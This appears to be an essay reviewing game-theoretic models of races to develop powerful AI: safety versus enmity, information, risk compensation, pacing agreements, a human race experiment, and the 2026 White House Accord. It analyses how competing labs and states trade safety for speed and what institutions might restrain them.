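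The step from bids to nuclear risk is harder to defend. In the all-pay auction each player pays only its own bid, but a nuclear war harms both sides, whoever causes it. If each side independently ran a 33% risk, the chance of war would be about 56%. The war of attrition is more realistic because both players pay the same amount. In either game, though, the winner still collects the prize after paying, while a nuclear war may leave no prize to collect. The calculation shows that rational leaders could accept a very large risk, but the 33% figure is not a forecast of the risk they would accept.

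Dafoe takes some comfort in rational players stopping short of certain disaster in these games, but he thinks real races could be much worse. Leaders may be playing for the first time, and he repeats a joke among economists that the way to raise $100 is to hold an all-pay auction for $10. Leaders may also misjudge the risk of unprecedented accidents, or want to win for the sake of winning. If a leader's honour or regime is at stake, they may lose more by backing down than the material prize is worth. He also suggests that commercial pressure contributed to excessive risks, with fatal results, in Boeing's 737 MAX and in Uber's effort to catch up in self-driving cars.

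Another of his reasons is that it is hard to agree on restraint when rivals cannot observe how carefully the others are working. People may also disagree about which methods are safe, and each organisation is inclined to believe in its own. Each may then think the other reckless and take more risk in response, even though both think they are being careful.

### Enmity and the leader's safety

Unlike an auction, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has a separate term for a disaster that destroys the prize. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

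A team receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team rates a rival's victory than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2. Winning is then worth about s − 0.2 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. The second team therefore gains by overtaking only if s is greater than 0.2/e, so the leader can choose s = 0.2/e without giving it a reason to overtake. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

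With enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the same lead gives a safety of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. In both cases the leader would like to be safer, but it cuts corners because the second team would otherwise win by cutting more.

Enmity can be purely commercial, since a company may dread a rival's victory simply because the winner takes all the profit. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner must give away half the prize and every firm values the donations as much as its own profit, the pledge halves effective enmity. In the example, this would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, provided the firms trusted the winner to pay.

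Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, enmity is 1 and information is public, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

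A more recent model also implies that fewer competitors are better, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

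### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% if each knows only its own (private information) and 42% if each knows both (public information). A team that knows it is slightly behind can guarantee a win by being slightly less safe, whereas a team that knows no capabilities would be accepting a definite risk for a small improvement in its odds. In the model, complete ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of information, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little.

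This apparent argument for secrecy assumes that the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax that assumption for two states by adding a parameter for decisiveness, which measures how reliably better performance brings victory. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance when it is 20.

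More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to change who wins. When capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger, making public information less risky than private information, unless the race is highly decisive. Secrecy is therefore a poor general policy, though it might help in a race that a tiny lead would settle.

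The race for the atomic bomb shows how uncertainty about a rival can add to the pressure. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the eventual loser's work has more influence on safety relative to the winner's. Safety is then partly a public good, so each state has a reason to leave some of the safety work to the other.

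### Deploying now or waiting

In the models so far, each team makes one choice about safety. But a state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce the risks it poses to both sides. In this setting, the closest race is not always the most dangerous.

If the two states are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. Catching up therefore adds to the danger. But if they are bitter enemies and the laggard is not far behind, it may gamble on an unsafe version, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it has less need to gamble, and the shared risk falls. Holding a rival back could therefore increase the risk if it leaves the rival capable and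 desperate. Armstrong and colleagues' formula doesn't capture this danger, because in it a bigger lead always lets the leader be safer.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the most powerful version of a weapon carries a 30% risk of disaster, so two states use a weaker version with a 5% risk. Research then reduces the powerful version's risk to 12%, and both states switch to it, more than doubling the risk each takes. If the research had reduced the risk to 3%, the switch would have made everyone safer. This effect, called risk compensation, arises when states are not already using the riskiest versions. It can cancel only part of the benefit of safety research or reverse it.

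*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early however large the potential catastrophe is. This can happen when coming second is a serious disadvantage and a disaster would hit everyone. A player who expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system cannot escape the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The size does matter if the player believes that waiting would make a disaster less likely, for example because its rival is more careful.

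### How people behaved in a small race

All these results assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 172 pairs of people compete in an online race. Each person played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

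Unsafe choices also increased a player's private risk. A winner could lose everything earned in the task. The probability of this was the share of rounds played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, someone who played Unsafe in six of nine rounds and won had a 40% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People did not play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers later added the 10% version to test their model's prediction that differences would be larger at lower risk.

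They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants tended to play Unsafe after their opponent did. When a participant was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. This fits the worry that one careless competitor makes others careless. But each choice depends on everything that happened in earlier rounds, so the association may not be causal.

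The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this association was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated association was in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm the results.

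The design also limits what the results can show about competition. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without one. In each round, two players earned 2 units each if both played Unsafe but only 1 each if both played Safe, so some people may have played Unsafe for the immediate money rather than to keep up. Participants risked only their own earnings, whereas the race models for AI concern a disaster that would also harm the loser.

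## When rivals can stop racing: externalities, institutions and agreements

Dafoe's lens on governance begins with externalities, such as a disaster that harms the loser of a race as well as the winner. He asks how far the effects spread and whether any institution can make the decision-makers take them into account. A suitable institution has to cover the right territory and subject, and the people affected have to accept it as representing them. It also needs technical expertise, competent administration, and enough influence to change people's incentives. Dafoe calls this match institutional fit.

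Self-driving cars are a fairly easy case because traffic safety agencies already deal with their main externality, the danger that driving software poses to other road users. The agencies mostly need new methods, such as testing software in simulators and studying crash statistics from whole fleets. They also have to divide liability between makers and users and prepare for a hacker who takes over an entire fleet.

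Fit is worse when people disagree about the goal. Some American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the software makes mistakes, it can't give both groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and equally well-calibrated predictions all at once. A regulator can't remove the bias until the public decides which kind of equality it wants.

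Rivalry between great powers is the hardest case. The externality affects the whole world, and no global institution can make a great power comply. Even a shared goal may not help. Governments agree that nuclear war would be terrible, but they have not managed to cut the world's arsenal to a few hundred warheads.

### Ways out of a race

Dafoe describes some ways out of a race that require only one state to act. A government can drop out when it decides the risk is excessive, so it helps to give leaders better estimates of the danger and easier ways to back down. The rival may respond by becoming more ambitious, but Dafoe thinks this usually offsets only part of the benefit. A state could also end the race by force, which may be as dangerous as the race itself.

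Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, urge the United States to pursue safety alone and with China. They argue that a country that races may lose, may provoke a war, or may build an AI nobody can control. They add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States would give up less by holding back than talk of a race suggests, though Chinese policy could change.

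Mutual restraint requires the rivals to agree on which actions are too dangerous, observe each other's compliance, and punish violations. The main obstacle is the difficulty of observing compliance, because of what Dafoe calls the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who sees enough of a data centre to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model there may also learn how to copy the work or where to attack the facility.

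A specialised third party could take over some of this work from diplomats by publishing standards of safe conduct, ruling on violations, and handling information that states would not give each other directly. Dafoe's examples are the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization. A stronger version would resemble the Atomic Development Authority that American officials proposed in 1946, which would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials itself.

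### Harder to control than nuclear weapons

Dafoe, drawing on his earlier work with Zaidi, argues that military AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons for several reasons. Its dangerous uses are harder to separate from its beneficial ones, and restraint means giving up more because AI has far greater civilian value. The know-how and equipment are more widespread, and the risks are harder to understand than those of a nuclear explosion. Verification is also harder, because states can detect nuclear tests and restrict centrifuges, but cyberweapons are hard to observe and run on chips with many ordinary uses.

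His remaining reason is that each improvement in AI may bring a further advantage, however far ahead a state already is. With nuclear weapons, once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little, and Dafoe notes that China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. If AI has no such plateau, states have a continuing reason to race, and the balance of power is less stable. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two sides could both believe they would win a war.

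These are good reasons to doubt that a nuclear treaty could simply be copied, but they are stronger for some kinds of AI than for others. An agreement limited to the most advanced models might be easier to verify, because training them takes large data centres.

An institution strong enough to overrule great powers could end the anarchy between them, but Dafoe warns that it could also centralise too much power and, at worst, produce global totalitarianism. Yet he ends the chapter by suggesting that increasingly powerful technology and great-power competition may be incompatible with humanity's long-run flourishing. He doesn't say how to weigh these risks against each other. The answer depends partly on how much force an agreement would need. Monitoring may be enough if rivals would stop racing once they trusted each other, but an agreement would also need a way to punish violations if they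 would cheat whenever they could.

### Two kinds of race

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and ask why agreement is so hard.

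Their answer depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose two firms each earn $1 billion a year and discount future profits at 10% a year. A firm's own development raises its profits by 8% a year, and its rival's development lowers them by 4%. While either firm is developing, there is also a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs if it hasn't already. The disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

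Suppose for simplicity that each firm chooses once between stopping for good and racing forever. If both stop, each firm is worth 1/0.10, or $10 billion. If both race and the hazard is 6% a year, profits grow by 8 − 4 = 4% a year, so each firm is worth 1/(0.10 + 0.06 − 0.04), or $8.3 billion. The numbers are invented, but the formula comes from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Each cell below gives the firm's own value first and its rival's second, in billions of dollars.

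With a hazard of 6% a year, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 10, 10 | 5, 12.5 |
| **Firm races** | 12.5, 5 | 8.3, 8.3 |

With a hazard of 14% a year, it is a coordination problem:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 10, 10 | 3.6, 6.3 |
| **Firm races** | 6.3, 3.6 | 5, 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by racing whether its rival stops (12.5 against 10) or races (8.3 against 5). Both firms therefore race, although both would prefer to stop together. Neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone enforces it. In the coordination problem, a firm that expects its rival to stop also prefers to stop (10 against 6.3), and it races only if it expects its rival to race. Two firms that trusted each other to stop would therefore need no enforcement.

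If the hazard were 2%, each firm would be worth $12.5 billion if both raced, so the firms would have no collective-action problem. The public might still object, because these values leave out everyone else's losses.

Amodei's remark fits either table, because the firms prefer a joint stop in both. Hassabis's answer fits the coordination problem better, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going after its rivals paused. But an executive loses nothing by saying he would pause under a condition he doesn't expect to be met.

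### When to stop, and whether a rival will notice

The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop at any time but can't restart. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some proportion but also risks losing them. If its rival's technology stays fixed, the firm gains by continuing as long as the proportional increase in its profits exceeds the hazard.

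Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and doubles every two years. With the profit figures above, each firm keeps going until the hazard reaches 8%, which takes four years. If the firms could choose a stopping date together, they would stop after two years, when the hazard reaches 4%, because joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 4% a year. The cumulative chance of disaster is 6% if they stop after two years and 16% after four.

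The race ends after four years because each firm can see what the other does. A firm that stops knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that this reasoning can fail if news of a stop arrives late. With a constant hazard of 14%, as in the coordination table, racing forever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 12.5 years on average, though a joint stop is one too. When the news is faster, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may keep racing for a while after both would be better off stopping.

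That leaves a lot of time for detection, but only because each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each thinks there is a 42% chance that its rival is rational and a 58% chance that it will never stop. Stopping at once, in the hope that a rational rival does the same, is worth about $6.3 billion. Racing until news arrives that the rival has stopped is worth $6.1 billion if the news takes ten years on average, so rational firms can stop together. If the news takes five years, racing until it arrives is worth $6.4 billion, and neither firm ever stops.

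Better monitoring can therefore make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for proof. If monitoring improves enough, it helps again. When the news takes one year to arrive, a firm gains by stopping first, since a rational rival will soon follow. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then at most 30%. Monitoring can't fully replace trust, because seeing a reckless rival clearly doesn't make it stop. Claims about rivals therefore matter too, since American leaders who wrongly believed that China would never stop would have less reason to stop.

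The conclusion that danger makes firms stop assumes that the hazard ends when they stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remain dangerous after firms stop, only the growth of the risk restrains them. A severe but constant hazard would not stop them, because they would face it anyway. Firms facing more danger might race for longer, since they would have less future profit to protect.

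### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means advancing AI capabilities slowly enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). An open letter with more than 1,300 signatures urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics including Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Others, such as Marc Andreessen and Tyler Cowen, have argued versions of the claim that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead.

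Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximising firms would pace without government intervention. Each can now change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction of full speed, and the hazard is zero unless the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Suppose safety advances at half speed and the profit figures are the same as before. If the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the results are as follows:

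| Hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | What firms that respond to each other's progress can do |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Race, but not pace permanently |
| 2% to 4% a year | Either race or pace |
| Above 4% a year | Pace, but not race regardless of what happens |

Pacing at half speed gives up half the growth in profits. When both firms pace, each gives up half of 4%, so pacing is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 2%. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up half of 8%, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is more than 4%. If the hazard is between 2% and 4%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less growth by keeping pace with it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would be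 1% and 2%.

If safety hardly advanced, the cutoffs would approach 4% and 8%, the range in which a one-time choice between stopping and racing is a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing becomes possible there because firms can respond to each other, so if one speeds up, its rival may stop holding back. The kind of collective-action problem therefore depends on both the danger and whether firms can react to each other.

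However, pacing has to start before capabilities are far ahead of safety. Otherwise, a pause means years of lost growth and continued danger, and the leader may prefer to race forever. The model also has only two firms and no newcomers, so it can't show whether pacing would protect established companies, as some critics think.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm that develops a model in secret before deploying it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example above, with a hazard of 3%, firms can sustain pacing if the rival's reaction is delayed by no more than about eight years. With a hazard of 2.2%, the limit is about sixteen months. If the hazard is high enough, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting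 on unreleased models. States would find this harder to accept than companies would, because of the transparency-security tradeoff.

### How much a common rule might slow the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. When the labs race, each devotes 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would limit capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a halt. The period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 5.8%.

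A milder rule that delayed the end of the period by at most a year would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

A racing lab goes faster for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger its own research adds (the externality), and it can win a commercial prize from its rivals by arriving early (the contest). Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction achieved under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the reduction for the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction. If the probability under racing were 25%, the contest's average share would be 44%.

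These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate real risks. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly 50% on research, so the contest's large role is partly a result of that choice. The calibration also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because then no contest, however strong, makes labs settle on 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

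The result about one lab's restraint is more useful for policy. If one lab cuts its research to the common rule's level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this fall is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Dafoe's unilateral steps would therefore help in this model, but not nearly enough.

In principle, openness could replace a rule. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan finds that the labs would then slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

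### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure those controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

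Among Dafoe's questions about institutional fit, the accord does best on technical competence, because outside auditors would examine the companies' safety work. All six companies are American, so the accord doesn't reach the whole problem. It also has no penalties, so it has little influence over a company that expects to gain by breaking it. Its subject is too narrow to end a race. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the labs at all, because each still gains as much as before from arriving early.

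The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. In Gan's model, if every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. With a common rule on research as well, the probability would fall to 4.1%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, so it doesn't show whether the accord would produce anything like that much extra safety work.

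A rule on speed would face a legal problem that the accord mostly avoids. Competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to hold back, and even the companies' promise to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests that the law could treat agreements on safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That would not settle the critics' worry about protected profits, because his model leaves out prices and customers and so cannot measure customers' losses.
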